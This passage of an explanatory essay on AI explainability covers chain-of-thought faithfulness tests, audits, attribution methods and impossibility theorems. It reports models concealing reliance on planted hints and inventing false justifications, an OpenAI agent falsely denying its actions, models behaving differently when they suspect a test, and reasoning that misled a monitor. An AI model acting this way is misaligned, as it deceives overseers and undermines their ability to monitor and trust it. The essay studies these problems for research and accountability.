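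A model's answers under questioning can also differ from what it has done or would do. ABC News reported in October 2026 that an OpenAI agent had falsely denied what it had done. The UK AI Security Institute reported the same month that a Claude model often judged an act harmful when asked about it separately, yet carried it out in a test.

### Planting a hint

To test whether a chain of thought is faithful, researchers usually plant a hint. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, did this with 12 open models and 498 multiple-choice questions:

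1. Ask the model a question and record its answer, say B.
2. Ask again, but add a hint that points to a wrong answer, such as a Stanford professor's supposed belief that the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to C, assume that the hint influenced it.
4. Have another language model judge whether the reasoning acknowledges relying on the hint.

The test measures the percentage of answer switches in which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. It is useful because the researcher knows one real cause of the answer in advance.

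Turpin and colleagues introduced this kind of test in 2023, using GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. In one version, recounted by Barez and colleagues, Turpin's team reordered the options in the example questions so that the right answer was always in the same position, such as B. The models then often chose B on a new question even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36 percent on a set of tasks. Their explanations never mentioned the pattern and instead gave reasons for the wrong answer.

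In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic tested six kinds of hints on newer models that had learned to reason at length. According to Young's summary, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that changed its answers 25 percent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39 percent. The researchers also trained models by rewarding them for choosing wrong answers that hints pointed to. These models learned to use the hints but mentioned them less than 2 percent of the time. According to a Brazilian news story, Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026), they often made up false justifications.

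Young's own results are higher. Across the 12 models, the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7 percent of 10,276 switches. The lowest rate was 39.7 percent, for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash, and the highest was 89.9 percent, for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's size made little difference, but the kind of hint mattered a great deal:

| What the hint claimed | Reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
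| The model had given this answer before | 35.5% |
| A professor believed this answer | 53.9% |
| The question's metadata listed this answer | 69.9% |
| The automatic grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had got this answer from the key without permission | 79.4% |

These percentages also depend on how researchers run the test. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 percent, almost twice its score in Anthropic's study, and Young suggests this is partly because of more explicit hints and a broader definition of acknowledgment. Judging the same responses a second way raised the overall figure from 69.7 to 82.6 percent. Comparing models within one study is therefore safer than treating any of these numbers as the rate at which models reveal their reasons.

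People who read only the final answer learn much less. In a rougher keyword count, Young found signs of the hint in about 87.5 percent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 percent of the answers. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, mentioned the hint in 93 percent of its chains of thought and none of its answers. In 55.4 percent of cases in *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), the reasoning acknowledged the hint but the answer did not. In another 11.8 percent, neither mentioned it.

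Models can also give misleading reasons when nobody has planted a hint in the prompt. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak et al., 2025) reports that some models, asked separately whether X is bigger than Y and whether Y is bigger than X, argued for "yes" both times. Models contradicted themselves in this way at rates of up to 13 percent, though the rate was only 0.37 percent for DeepSeek-R1 and 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it reasoned before answering. These rates are far lower than the hint tests would suggest, but this method detects a bias only if it makes the model contradict itself.

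### When the reasoning leaves the hint out

A model might not mention a hint because doing so wouldn't help it reach the answer. *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning* suggests that the statements in a chain of thought generally do help the model reach the answer. For example, writing "13" helps a model calculate a perimeter, but writing "the professor said C" may not help it choose C.

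Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that a model's chain of thought may be incomplete without being unfaithful. They took chains of thought that didn't mention a hint and replaced each one with three dots. In many of their settings, this changed the model's answer more than 20 percent of the time, so the reasoning had mattered. They also gave models the question without the hint, along with the reasoning the models had written when the hint was present. This made the hinted answer more likely, which shows that the hint had influenced the answer through reasoning that never mentioned it.

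In their third test, they gave models multiple attempts. One small model given the professor hint had a nearly 90 percent chance of acknowledging the professor at least once in 16 attempts. Extra attempts made little difference to the small models when the hint was in metadata or in marks beside the options. The 90 percent figure may be too high, because the language model that judged the responses often reported an acknowledgment where people did not, and more attempts gave it more chances to make that mistake.

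Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission doesn't make the rest of the reasoning false. But someone who wants to know which inputs affected an answer still needs to know about the professor. That person will usually read one response rather than 16, and a detailed argument for C may convince them there was no other reason.

### Tasks that a model can't do silently

Another objection to the hint tests is that the hints are too easy to use. A model can copy a professor's answer without writing anything down, so its written reasoning may only justify an answer it has already chosen. In 2025, Emmons and colleagues argued that the reasoning should be more than a justification if the model has to work something out to use the hint. They tested the idea only on Google's Gemini models.

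Dhoot, Hao and Roe (2026), in *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation*, repeated the test on 11 models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The simple hint stated a wrong answer. The complex hint gave a rule for finding it, such as that the answer's position is the remainder when 37 × 14 is divided by 4. For each model, they measured how often it followed a hint without disclosing this in its reasoning, then subtracted how often it chose the same option with no hint. With simple hints, the difference ranged from 3 to 38 percentage points, and GPT-5.5 had the largest. With complex hints, it fell to about zero for most models and to 5 points for GPT-5.5. Opus 4.8 still followed the complex hints often, but almost always disclosed this in its reasoning.

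This supports the reply, with some reservations. A model may have ignored a complex hint because it couldn't work it out, or because it was less willing to cheat once it had to spell out the steps, and the experiment doesn't distinguish between these explanations. Models also differ in how much they can do without writing out their reasoning. On multi-digit multiplication, written reasoning raised GPT-5.5's accuracy by 44 to 56 percentage points but Opus 4.8's by at most 12. As models get better at calculating without writing, fewer tasks will require them to write out their steps.

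Dhoot and colleagues also found that models usually wrote out how they were using a complex hint, even when they could have used it without doing so. The researchers suspect that training encourages this habit. If so, different training could remove it, especially if developers penalized models for reasoning that a monitor flagged.

A more serious problem is that even when a model needs to write out its reasoning to reach an answer, it may not need to write down everything that influences the answer. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model diagnosing a patient. The model may have to convert laboratory values into other units step by step, but take the patient's age into account without mentioning it.

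To measure this, they ran the same cases with and without a piece of information, such as the patient's sex, and calculated

$$R=\frac{p_1-p_0}{p_1}$$

Here *p*₁ is how often the model gives the correct diagnosis with the information, and *p*₀ is how often it does so without the information. If the rates are 50 and 40 percent, *R* is 0.2, so the information must have influenced at least a fifth of the correct answers. The researchers then looked only at cases in which the model had less than a 1 percent chance of giving the correct diagnosis without a chain of thought. On a difficult diagnosis task, sex influenced at least 19 percent of the correct answers in such cases and another clinical detail influenced at least 24 percent, but the reasoning almost never acknowledged either.

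Bürger and colleagues expect a chain of thought to be revealing when what a monitor is looking for takes many sequential steps. That would explain why complex hints show up in the reasoning while a patient's sex does not. A plan to break into a computer system might take many steps, but a prejudice can sway a decision in one. A suspicion of being tested can too, which may be why researchers found it in Claude Opus 4.6's activations when it was absent from the model's reasoning, as The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* reports. Reading the chain of thought is therefore more promising for detecting an agent's elaborate scheme than for telling welfare applicants whether their sex counted against them.

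A model's reasoning can mislead a reader even when it contains useful evidence. Exame reports a simulation in which the UK AI Security Institute had GPT-6.2 Astra look for violations in records of what GPT-6 Astra had done. GPT-6.2 Astra missed 19 percent of the records with violations when it saw only the actions, and 51 percent when it also saw the full chain of thought. OpenAI has not published the number of records or explained the result. Perhaps the reasoning made some violations look justified, or the two models had similar blind spots. In other tests Exame mentions, monitors that read the reasoning caught problems they had missed when they saw only the actions.

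### Which of the four questions a model can answer

A stated reason is better suited to the input question than to the other three meanings of "why" in the Rotterdam example. "I chose C because the professor recommended it" names an input, and a researcher can check it by removing the mention of the professor. A chain of thought can also answer part of the mechanism question if the answer depends on the written steps, but some steps may be missing. Barez and colleagues describe how a model can write that a triangle's third side is 16, then add 13 instead without comment and get the right perimeter. The model must have worked out the 13 outside the text.

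A model generally can't identify which training examples caused its behavior, because it has no record of which ones changed its weights. It can only repeat what it has read about its training or guess. For example, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 answered in Russian, and its activations suggested that it took the user for a native Russian speaker, according to The Decoder. If asked, the model might have reported that impression, but it couldn't have looked up the faulty training data behind it.

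A language model also can't report its operator's purpose unless someone has disclosed it to the model. Suppose a lender instructs its website's chatbot to recommend a particular loan. The lender may not tell the chatbot that this loan is the most profitable, or that the lender kept adjusting the chatbot until more people applied. Even a completely faithful account of the chatbot's reasoning could then include the customer's income and the instruction to recommend the loan, but not the lender's profit.

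## The case for testing behaviour instead of explaining it

Some researchers would rather test a black box than explain it. They think people can rely on it if it works for the task and population in question. Grote, in *The Allure of Simplicity*, a paper on machine learning in healthcare, calls this position reliabilism. Its best-known defenders write about medicine, where doctors have long relied on treatments they did not understand.

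### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that doctors often learn that a treatment works long before they learn why. They prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it relieved pain. When he wrote, they had used lithium as a mood stabilizer for half a century and still weren't sure why it worked.

Convincing explanations have also misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible, because their theory implied that this would make the cancer less likely to return. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. London concludes that where theories are this unreliable, evidence that something works should count for more than an explanation of why it should work. Doctors' judgment is opaque too, since they often can't explain how they weigh a patient's age and other illnesses.

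If a hospital chooses a readable model over a more accurate black box, some patients will be misdiagnosed as a result. London therefore calls a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice" unless there is evidence that patients gain something in return. The argument is stronger for medical images than for tabular data, where readable models often lose little accuracy. London wants regulators to treat models somewhat like drugs and approve them only for specified uses. Developers would test a model on several datasets, find out where it becomes inaccurate, compare it with usual care in a trial that measures patients' health, and keep checking it after release.

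One of London's examples shows a difficulty with testing behaviour instead of explaining it. A neural network that predicted which pneumonia patients would die was more accurate than the alternatives, but it rated people with asthma as being at lower risk than average. They did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. Rich Caruana and colleagues preferred a less accurate model that they could read and correct. London replies that the network correctly predicted who dies under standard care, and that the mistake would be to use it to decide who needs care.

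That is true, but accuracy tests on past patients would not have revealed the mistake, because the asthma patients in the test data had also received intensive care. A trial could have revealed it, but patients might have died after being sent home. A doctor who could see how the model treated asthma would have noticed the mistake beforehand. Cinà, Röber and colleagues argue more generally in *Why we do need explainable AI for healthcare* (2025) that explanations can help developers discard an implausible model before it reaches a trial. They accept that trials are better evidence of whether a tool works, but note that trials are slow and expensive and often enroll unrepresentative patients.

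### What people want explanations for

The philosopher Maya Krishnan, whose 2020 article is the subject of Pedeferri's *Against Interpretability* (2021), raises the more general objection that "interpretable" has no precise meaning when applied to algorithms, so nobody can tell whether a technique has made an algorithm interpretable. People also usually want interpretability for the sake of something else, such as making sure that a decision is justified or that a system doesn't discriminate. Researchers who call the lack of interpretability "the problem" are mistaking one possible solution for the problem, and may overlook better ones.

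Amsterdam's experience with Smart Check supports Krishnan's argument about discrimination, because the model's bias showed up in error counts and not in its curves. The argument is less convincing when someone wants to contest a decision. If a welfare model is right 95 percent of the time, a woman it has flagged still doesn't know whether she is one of its mistakes. She needs to know what it relied on in her case, which might be a mistyped record.

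Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that explanations of a model's decisions about individual patients offer a "false hope". Suppose a heat map marks the part of a chest x-ray that contributed most to a diagnosis of pneumonia. That part may contain signs of disease along with much else, and the map doesn't show which of these the model used. A doctor may assume that the model used the same features she would have. Ghassemi and her co-authors recommended thorough validation, including on data from other hospitals, and opposed requiring explanations.

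They were less pessimistic about explanations that cover many cases. In a 2020 talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi called for aggressive audits and thought explanations could help auditors find bias. In her view, doctors need to know when a model is likely to be wrong, for example because it was trained on data from a different population.

Cinà and colleagues reply that the argument about single patients applies mostly to images, because a single pixel has no meaning by itself. A lab result such as a glucose level is meaningful to a doctor, so if an explanation shows that the model treated a result she finds worrying as harmless, she has a reason to doubt that prediction. This helps only if the explanation is faithful. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI*, however, argues that even an approximate explanation can improve a user's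 working understanding of a system.

### Hurricane forecasts from a black box

Hurricane forecasting shows how people can come to rely on a black box because of its record. Traditional models calculate a storm's path from the physics of the atmosphere, while Google DeepMind's model learned patterns from past weather. In KJZZ's *How AI is transforming hurricane forecasts* (2026), the meteorologist Michael Lowry says of such models, "We don't know why they might get a forecast right." Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher, says this makes forecasters a little uncomfortable.

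The US National Hurricane Center uses the model anyway. According to WLRN's *How AI technology is impacting hurricane forecasting* (2026), the center and its partners tested AI tools before using them for any operational decision. An AFP report in The Straits Times, *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots*, says the center began using AI models in its operations in late June 2025. In 2026, it added DeepMind's model to some of the model blends its forecasters consult.

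The record since then is strong. James Franklin, a former branch chief at the center, measured how far each forecast position was from the storm's actual position. Through September 6 of the 2026 season, DeepMind's track forecasts beat the official ones by up to 30 percent at five days, and the two were about even on storm strength (Lowry, *The AI hurricane model that continues to blow away the competition*, Local 10, 2026). Google DeepMind (2026) reports that its three-day forecasts are, on average, as good as earlier models' two-day ones. The center's Wallace Hogsett puts more weight on a whole season than on any one storm (Freedman, *The best hurricane forecasts of 2025 came from an AI model*, 2025).

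A good record on one task doesn't guarantee good results on another. In 2025, an AI model from Europe's weather center did well on storm tracks, but its forecasts of storm strength were worse than estimates based only on typical past storms. AI models are also weak at forecasting rare events. Kieu (2026), in *Why AI has trouble predicting the fury of hurricane intensity*, explains that detailed observations are sparse over the open ocean, where important stages of a hurricane's development occur. AI models therefore have less data for learning to predict sudden strengthening, such as when Hurricane Polo went from a tropical storm to Category 5 in 24 hours in September 2026.

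Forecasters also don't follow the model blindly. Its predictions for Hurricane Lowell jumped from one run to the next, while the official forecast shifted gradually. Evacuations are easier to plan around a steady forecast, so the center accepts some loss of accuracy to provide one.

Hurricane forecasts are unusually easy to test because the storm's path is known within days and the forecast doesn't affect it. By contrast, a city that investigates only the welfare recipients its model flags will never learn how much fraud the model missed.

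### How a behavioral audit works

An audit is an investigation of a system by someone other than its builders. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back (2024)* argues that auditors must at least be able to send inputs to the system and see its outputs. This access gives them concrete evidence about the system itself, whatever kind of model it contains, and lets them try out cases before a real person is affected.

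The simplest test uses pairs of inputs that differ in one respect, as Lighthouse Reports did in Rotterdam. To audit a program that scores job applications, for example, an auditor could submit each résumé twice, once with a man's name and once with a woman's. The average effect over *n* résumés is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[f(x_i,\text{woman})-f(x_i,\text{man})\bigr]$$

where *f* is the score and *x*<sub>i</sub> is everything else on résumé *i*. Any consistent difference must come from the name. The auditor should also look at the individual differences, because a penalty for women in engineering could cancel out a bonus in nursing. And a name may suggest age or social class as well as gender, so it takes several names to separate these.

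A system can pass this test and still treat groups differently, as Smart Check did with nationality, which was not among its inputs. To find such a gap, auditors compare error rates, such as

$$\text{false-positive rate}=\frac{\text{people wrongly flagged}}{\text{all people who should not be flagged}}$$

If a model flags 60 of 1,000 honest applicants in one group and 90 of 1,000 in another, its false positive rates are 6 and 9 percent. The comparison doesn't show whether the gap comes from the choice of inputs, biased training labels or real differences in people's circumstances. Calculating these rates requires knowing who was honest, so someone has to investigate a random sample of people, including some the model did not flag.

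A randomized experiment on a live system can show how it affects people. A hospital could turn on a model's warnings in a randomly chosen half of its wards and compare death rates. With enough wards, the two halves should be similar in other ways, so a clear difference in deaths is probably due to the warnings. The result includes the effect of doctors' reactions to the warnings, which nobody could learn from the model's weights. Such experiments usually need the operator's cooperation, though outsiders can run smaller ones on advertising systems and feeds with accounts they create.

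An auditor can establish that an input changes the output, or that using a system changes people's lives, without examining the model's internals, but the steps in between remain unknown. If a woman's name lowers a résumé's score, the network might have an internal feature for gender, or it might respond to names that were rare in its training data. A developer trying to repair the model probably needs to know which, though a rejected applicant may not.

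### Cases nobody tried

The main weakness of testing is that it covers only the cases someone tries. Suppose auditors test a system on *n* randomly chosen cases and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. This falls to 5 percent when

$$p\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 3,000 tests without a failure, the auditors still can't confidently rule out a failure rate of 0.1 percent, which would mean 1,000 failures in a million uses. Even that limit assumes that the tests resemble real use. Smart Check's bias nearly vanished in tests but returned in the pilot. That is a good reason to keep monitoring a system after release, though by then its mistakes affect real people.

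Language models add another difficulty because they can behave differently when they suspect a test, and Claude Opus 4.6's activations suggest that it often suspected one. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models especially prone to "metagaming", roughly reasoning about the test instead of the task, respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Tests can therefore make a model look worse than it is, as well as better. Models that did better on the test still tended to do better in real use, so the results were more useful for comparing models than for estimating how often each would misbehave.

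### Questions that need more than queries

Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that auditors often need much more than the ability to query a system. With access to the weights, auditors can use gradients rather than guesswork to search for inputs that cause failures. They can also train the model a little further to check whether earlier training removed a dangerous ability or only suppressed it. If a separate filter blocks harmful answers, auditors who can only query the finished product may never learn what the model does without it. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see documents about how the developer built and tested the system.

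The access auditors need depends on what they want to know. Querying a system is enough to find out whether women's names lower a score, but it is a poor way to find out whether some rare phrase makes a model behave dangerously, because there are too many phrases to try.

In October 2026, the evaluation group METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of causing a catastrophe by pursuing aims their developers did not intend (misalignment). METR's best guess was that the claim was correct as of July, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, not because it was confident in Anthropic's safeguards or training. In a heading of *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thezvi writes that METR questioned the methodology but affirmed that the risk was low. METR called the company's risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

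METR also doubted that Anthropic's methods would have detected a higher risk. This is a serious problem because a reassuring result is evidence of safety only to the extent that a dangerous model would have been less likely to produce it. DeepMind's hurricane record meets this standard, since a bad model would have shown large errors within a season. A language model that behaves well in ordinary work may not have had an opportunity to cause a catastrophe, and nobody can safely give it a few hundred such opportunities to measure how often it would.

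Access affected METR's conclusions too. Anthropic had given METR an unredacted risk report on Claude Opus 4.6 for an earlier review (METR, 2026). In October, examples missing from the public version of the newer report led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR's agreement rested mostly on what the models could not yet do, so it provides little evidence about the more capable models that follow.

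## Do explanations match what the model computes?

People who hold the five views expect different answers to this question. Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation must be wrong in some cases, while Ribeiro and his colleagues think an approximation of a model can be accurate enough for cases similar to the one being explained. Researchers who read activations test an explanation by changing an activation and checking whether the output changes as expected. Those who ask a language model for its reasons have found that whether those reasons match its computation depends heavily on the task. Defenders of testing think a system's record matters more than whether anyone can explain it correctly.

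Much of the evidence concerns attributions, including heat maps of images.

### Heat maps of networks with random weights

A network's weights hold what it learned in training, so a faithful explanation of its output should change a great deal if the weights are replaced with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) turned this into a test in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. They randomized the weights of image classifiers layer by layer, starting from the output. At each stage, they made new heat maps for the same images and measured how similar these were to the trained network's heat maps.

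Guided backpropagation and guided Grad-CAM failed because their heat maps hardly changed even when the network had no trained weights left. Guided backpropagation works like an ordinary gradient, except that it discards negative values as it moves back through the layers. Its maps mostly trace the outlines of objects. Adebayo and colleagues found them strikingly similar to the output of an edge detector, a simple program that finds outlines without using any network. A developer looking for faults in the network would learn only about the photo from such a map.

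Plain gradients and ordinary Grad-CAM passed the test, but integrated gradients gave a mixed result. Its heat map of a bird still showed a recognizable bird after several blocks of the network had random weights. The method multiplies gradients by each pixel's difference from the baseline, so when the baseline is black, bright pixels tend to get large attributions whatever the network does with them. But the signs of the attributions were scrambled almost immediately, so a pixel that had counted toward the network's answer might now count against it.

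In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels in the training data. A network can memorize shuffled labels, but it can't learn anything from them that helps with new images. For handwritten digits, integrated gradients still produced maps that clearly showed the digit's shape. They thought an analyst could mistake these maps for legitimate explanations.

Passing these tests shows only that a method's output depends on the weights and labels, not that it is faithful to the model. Failing them may not prove that a method is unfaithful. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the results depend on the images and the task. In its experiment, networks learned to classify images containing more than one object by only one of the objects. Guided backpropagation then highlighted the correct object, and its maps differed from those of a random network, so it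 passed this version of the test, as plain gradients did. Anyone relying on a heat map should therefore test the method on the task at hand, because its results on other images may not carry over.

### Methods that disagree about the same prediction

If two methods explain the same prediction differently, they can't both be right unless they measure different things. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly used these methods. Twenty-two almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the results conflict. One described a loan denial where the applicant's bankruptcy made denial more likely according to one explanation and less likely according to another.

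The data scientists cared less about the exact numbers than about which inputs came out on top, in what order and with what sign. Krishna and colleagues therefore measured each of these separately. For the first, they used

$$\text{agreement}=\frac{\text{number of inputs in both top-}k\text{ lists}}{k}$$

and stricter versions counted an input only if it also had the same rank or sign in both lists.

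One study applied six explanation methods, including LIME, SHAP and integrated gradients, to models trained on four datasets. One of the datasets covered 4,937 criminal defendants and had seven inputs. On that dataset, 10 of the 15 possible pairs of methods sometimes ranked the inputs in roughly opposite orders. The methods seemed to agree better on which five inputs were most important, but some overlap was guaranteed because any two lists of five chosen from seven inputs must share at least three.

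Agreement was worse for news articles, where each word was an input. In most comparisons, fewer than a tenth of the top 11 words had the same rank in both lists. For photos, agreement depended on the size of the image regions being ranked. LIME and SHAP both ranked large patches and had a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 means identical rankings. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, another gradient method, ranked individual pixels and had a correlation of 0.001.

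Some of this disagreement is harmless because the methods measure different things, as LIME and SHAP can in the loan example. Disagreement is harmful when users assume the methods measure the same thing and have no good way to choose between them.

Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people from universities and companies pairs of explanations for the same defendant. When participants thought the two disagreed, they chose SHAP 66.7 percent of the time when it was available and the gradient × input method only 7 percent of the time. About a third of the reasons they gave concerned the method's theory or how recently it was published. Another third were that the explanation matched the participant's intuition, which tests whether an explanation is plausible rather than faithful. Of the 14 participants who had met such conflicts in their own work, seven used personal rules of thumb, five had no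 way to resolve the conflict, and only two proposed measuring which explanation was more faithful. The sample is small, but the results give little reason to think that practitioners usually pick the right explanation.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes letting developers adjust during training how much the explanation methods disagree. More agreement could spare users some confusion, but two methods can agree and both leave out what matters, as SHAP and integrated gradients did with the two loan models.

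Explanations produced by the same method can also conflict because the models differ. Suppose income and rent are so closely correlated that one model relies mainly on income and another, equally accurate, relies mainly on rent. If the operator retrains and gets the other model, the ranking of inputs must either change or be wrong about one of the models, unless it leaves income and rent unranked. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when inputs are correlated like this, no ranking can be faithful to each model, stable across retraining and complete. The proof has been verified in Lean, a proof-checking language. Someone turned down for a loan two years running could therefore be given a different main reason the second time, even though nothing about her had changed.

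### When attributions do no better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves a stronger result about methods that are both complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the difference between the score and the baseline, a condition Lundberg and Lee call local accuracy. It is linear if, whenever the model adds up a separate function of each input, each input gets the attribution that its own function would have received alone. SHAP and integrated gradients have both properties, which researchers have often taken as a reason to trust them.

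The theorem concerns what the model does near a particular case, such as whether its output would rise or fall if one input increased a little. It makes two assumptions. First, the input can vary within a range around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside that range. Second, the model belongs to a class flexible enough to behave one way near the case and differently farther away, as neural networks of ordinary size are.

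Suppose the lender's model used only hours of late-night browsing, and gave 0.05 to someone who did none and 0.55 to a woman who did three hours. The attribution for her browsing would be 0.50 whether the score rose steadily with each hour or peaked at 0.80 after two hours and then fell. But browsing an hour less would lower her score in the first case and raise it in the second.

Bilodeau and colleagues show that the same thing can happen with any number of inputs. For any behavior near the case and any attribution, they can construct a model that has both, by adjusting what it does elsewhere. Someone who has only the attribution therefore can't tell two opposite behaviors apart. If she uses it to decide whether the model is sensitive to an input, then in the worst case

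$$\text{true-positive rate}\le\text{false-positive rate}$$

Using an attribution to judge whether an input affects a model's output may be no more reliable than tossing a coin, so an attribution of zero doesn't show that the input has no effect. As an example of this mistake, Bilodeau and colleagues point to a published analysis of cancer trials that treated Shapley values close to zero as evidence that some eligibility rules made no difference to the survival results.

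A worst case may be rare in practice, so the researchers also ran experiments. They trained ten networks on each of five tabular datasets and three image datasets. For 20 cases per dataset, they varied one input at a time by up to 10 percent of its range and checked whether attributions could predict how the network responded. SHAP and integrated gradients were close to guessing in almost every experiment. LIME and plain gradients sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images all the methods were close to guessing.

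These results show that people can't safely use SHAP values to decide what to change, but they don't make SHAP wrong about the question it was designed for. The theorem doesn't apply to simple enough models. For example, if a model is just a weighted sum, all these methods describe it correctly.

However, *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves that attributions to single inputs can fail even for extremely simple functions with one group of correlated inputs, and proposes giving attributions to groups of inputs as well. In the loan example, a reader could then tell the models apart, because the explanation could give 0.10 to each habit and 0.30 to the pair under *f*, but 0.25 to each habit and nothing to the pair under *g*.

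Bilodeau and colleagues' own remedy is to decide exactly what one wants to know and query the model until the answer is clear. Suppose someone wants to know whether moving an input by up to δ can change the output by more than ε, and the output never changes faster than *L* times the input. Testing *n* random values in that range never gives a false alarm, and the chance of detecting a real effect is at least

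$$1-\Bigl(1-\frac{2\varepsilon}{L\delta}\Bigr)^n$$

If δ is 5 percent, ε is 1 percent and *L* is 1, five queries give a 92 percent chance of detection. The number of queries needed grows exponentially with the number of inputs that can change together. For ten pixels of a watermark on an x-ray, it takes about 20,000 queries to raise the chance of detection above 90 percent. This approach resembles what Lighthouse Reports did in Rotterdam, and it works well for questions about one or two inputs.

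### How short can a completely faithful explanation be?

The theorem about attributions leaves open whether some other kind of explanation could describe a powerful model perfectly. In *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, Suzuki and Wang (2026) prove that four conditions can't all hold at once: the AI works in a complex environment, it performs well, its explanation is readable, and the explanation is completely faithful.

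They define "completely faithful" strictly. A computer must be able to work out from the explanation, as precisely as anyone likes, the probability that the AI gives to every possible output. They don't try to define "readable", but assume that an explanation has to be reasonably short for a person to read it. Their central inequality, leaving out some small terms, is

$$-\log_2 Q(y\mid x)+L\,|e|\;\ge\;C(y\mid x)$$

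Here *x* is the input, *y* is the correct output, and *Q* is the probability that the AI assigns to *y*, so the first term is small when the AI performs well. The explanation *e* has |*e*| characters, each taking at most *L* bits to store. *C*, a standard measure of complexity, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces *y* from *x*.

The inequality holds because the explanation can serve as part of such a program. A computer could use it to calculate the AI's probabilities, and would then need only a short code to pick out *y* from the likely outputs. The explanation and the code together can't be shorter than the shortest program. Suppose the shortest program for a detailed image is 10 million bits long, and the code needs 4 million bits when a good AI supplies the probabilities. The explanation must then be about 6 million bits long, or roughly 860,000 characters of plain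 text, which is longer than most novels.

The result is weaker for the decisions people most often want explained. The shortest program for a very short output is never much longer than the output itself, so for a model that only answers yes or no, the right side of the inequality is tiny and an explanation of any length satisfies it. Suzuki and Wang note that counting a network's internal numbers as part of its output would extend the result to explanations of its internal steps.

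According to *The Explainability Trilemma*, an article about evidence for AI safety claims, Shrisha Rao proved in 2025 that an explanation simpler than the model must disagree with it on at least one input. This is a precise version of Rudin's argument. Rao also proved that no set of regulations can guarantee unrestricted AI capability, simple explanations and low explanation error at once.

But the inputs on which they disagree may never occur. The article gives the example of a model that reads retina scans, where a simple explanation might be wrong only about physically impossible scans. Similarly, LIME's second copy of *f* in the loan example would never be wrong if the lender only scored people with at least one of the two habits. It would mislead once the lender began scoring people with neither, so anyone relying on such an explanation needs to keep checking that the inputs haven't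 changed.

An explanation can also avoid error by covering less. A true counterfactual about one decision doesn't conflict with either theorem, because it doesn't describe the whole model. Suzuki and Wang similarly recommend explaining only the parts of an AI's behavior that matter for its use. They leave the question of how accurate a short, partial explanation can be to future research. Their theorem and Rao's rule out a perfect summary of a complex model, but they are not evidence that a particular partial explanation is bad.

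### Three measures of faithfulness that pick three different winners

If explanations can only be partly faithful, people need a way to measure how faithful they are. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, show that common measures can contradict each other. Three of them are:

- *Infidelity*: how far the attributions are from the changes in score that actually occur when someone alters the inputs. Lower is better.
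- *Sufficiency*: how much the score falls when the model gets only the inputs that the explanation ranks highest. Lower is better.
- *Comprehensiveness*: how much the score falls when someone removes those inputs and keeps the rest. Higher is better.

They construct a model with four yes-or-no inputs, which scores 20 when all four are present. Removing only the first input lowers the score by 12. Removing only the second, third or fourth lowers it by 3, 2 or 1. Here is how three explanations of the score of 20 do on each measure, using the top two inputs for sufficiency and comprehensiveness:

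| Explanation | Attributions to inputs 1 to 4 | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation is best on one measure. A correctly gives the effect of removing each input alone, so its infidelity is zero. But keeping only its top two inputs, 1 and 2, produces a score of just 1. C ranks inputs 3 and 4 highest. Removing either one barely changes the score because the other can largely replace it, but removing both lowers the score from 20 to 1, so C does best on comprehensiveness.

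An explanation that highlights two inputs could mean that the output needed them, that they were enough to produce it, or that changing either one would have a large effect. None of the measures is mistaken, because they test different claims. Shanklin and colleagues argue that faithfulness requires an explanation to be accurate but doesn't determine which of these claims it makes. A person has to decide which claim matters for their purpose before choosing a measure to test it.

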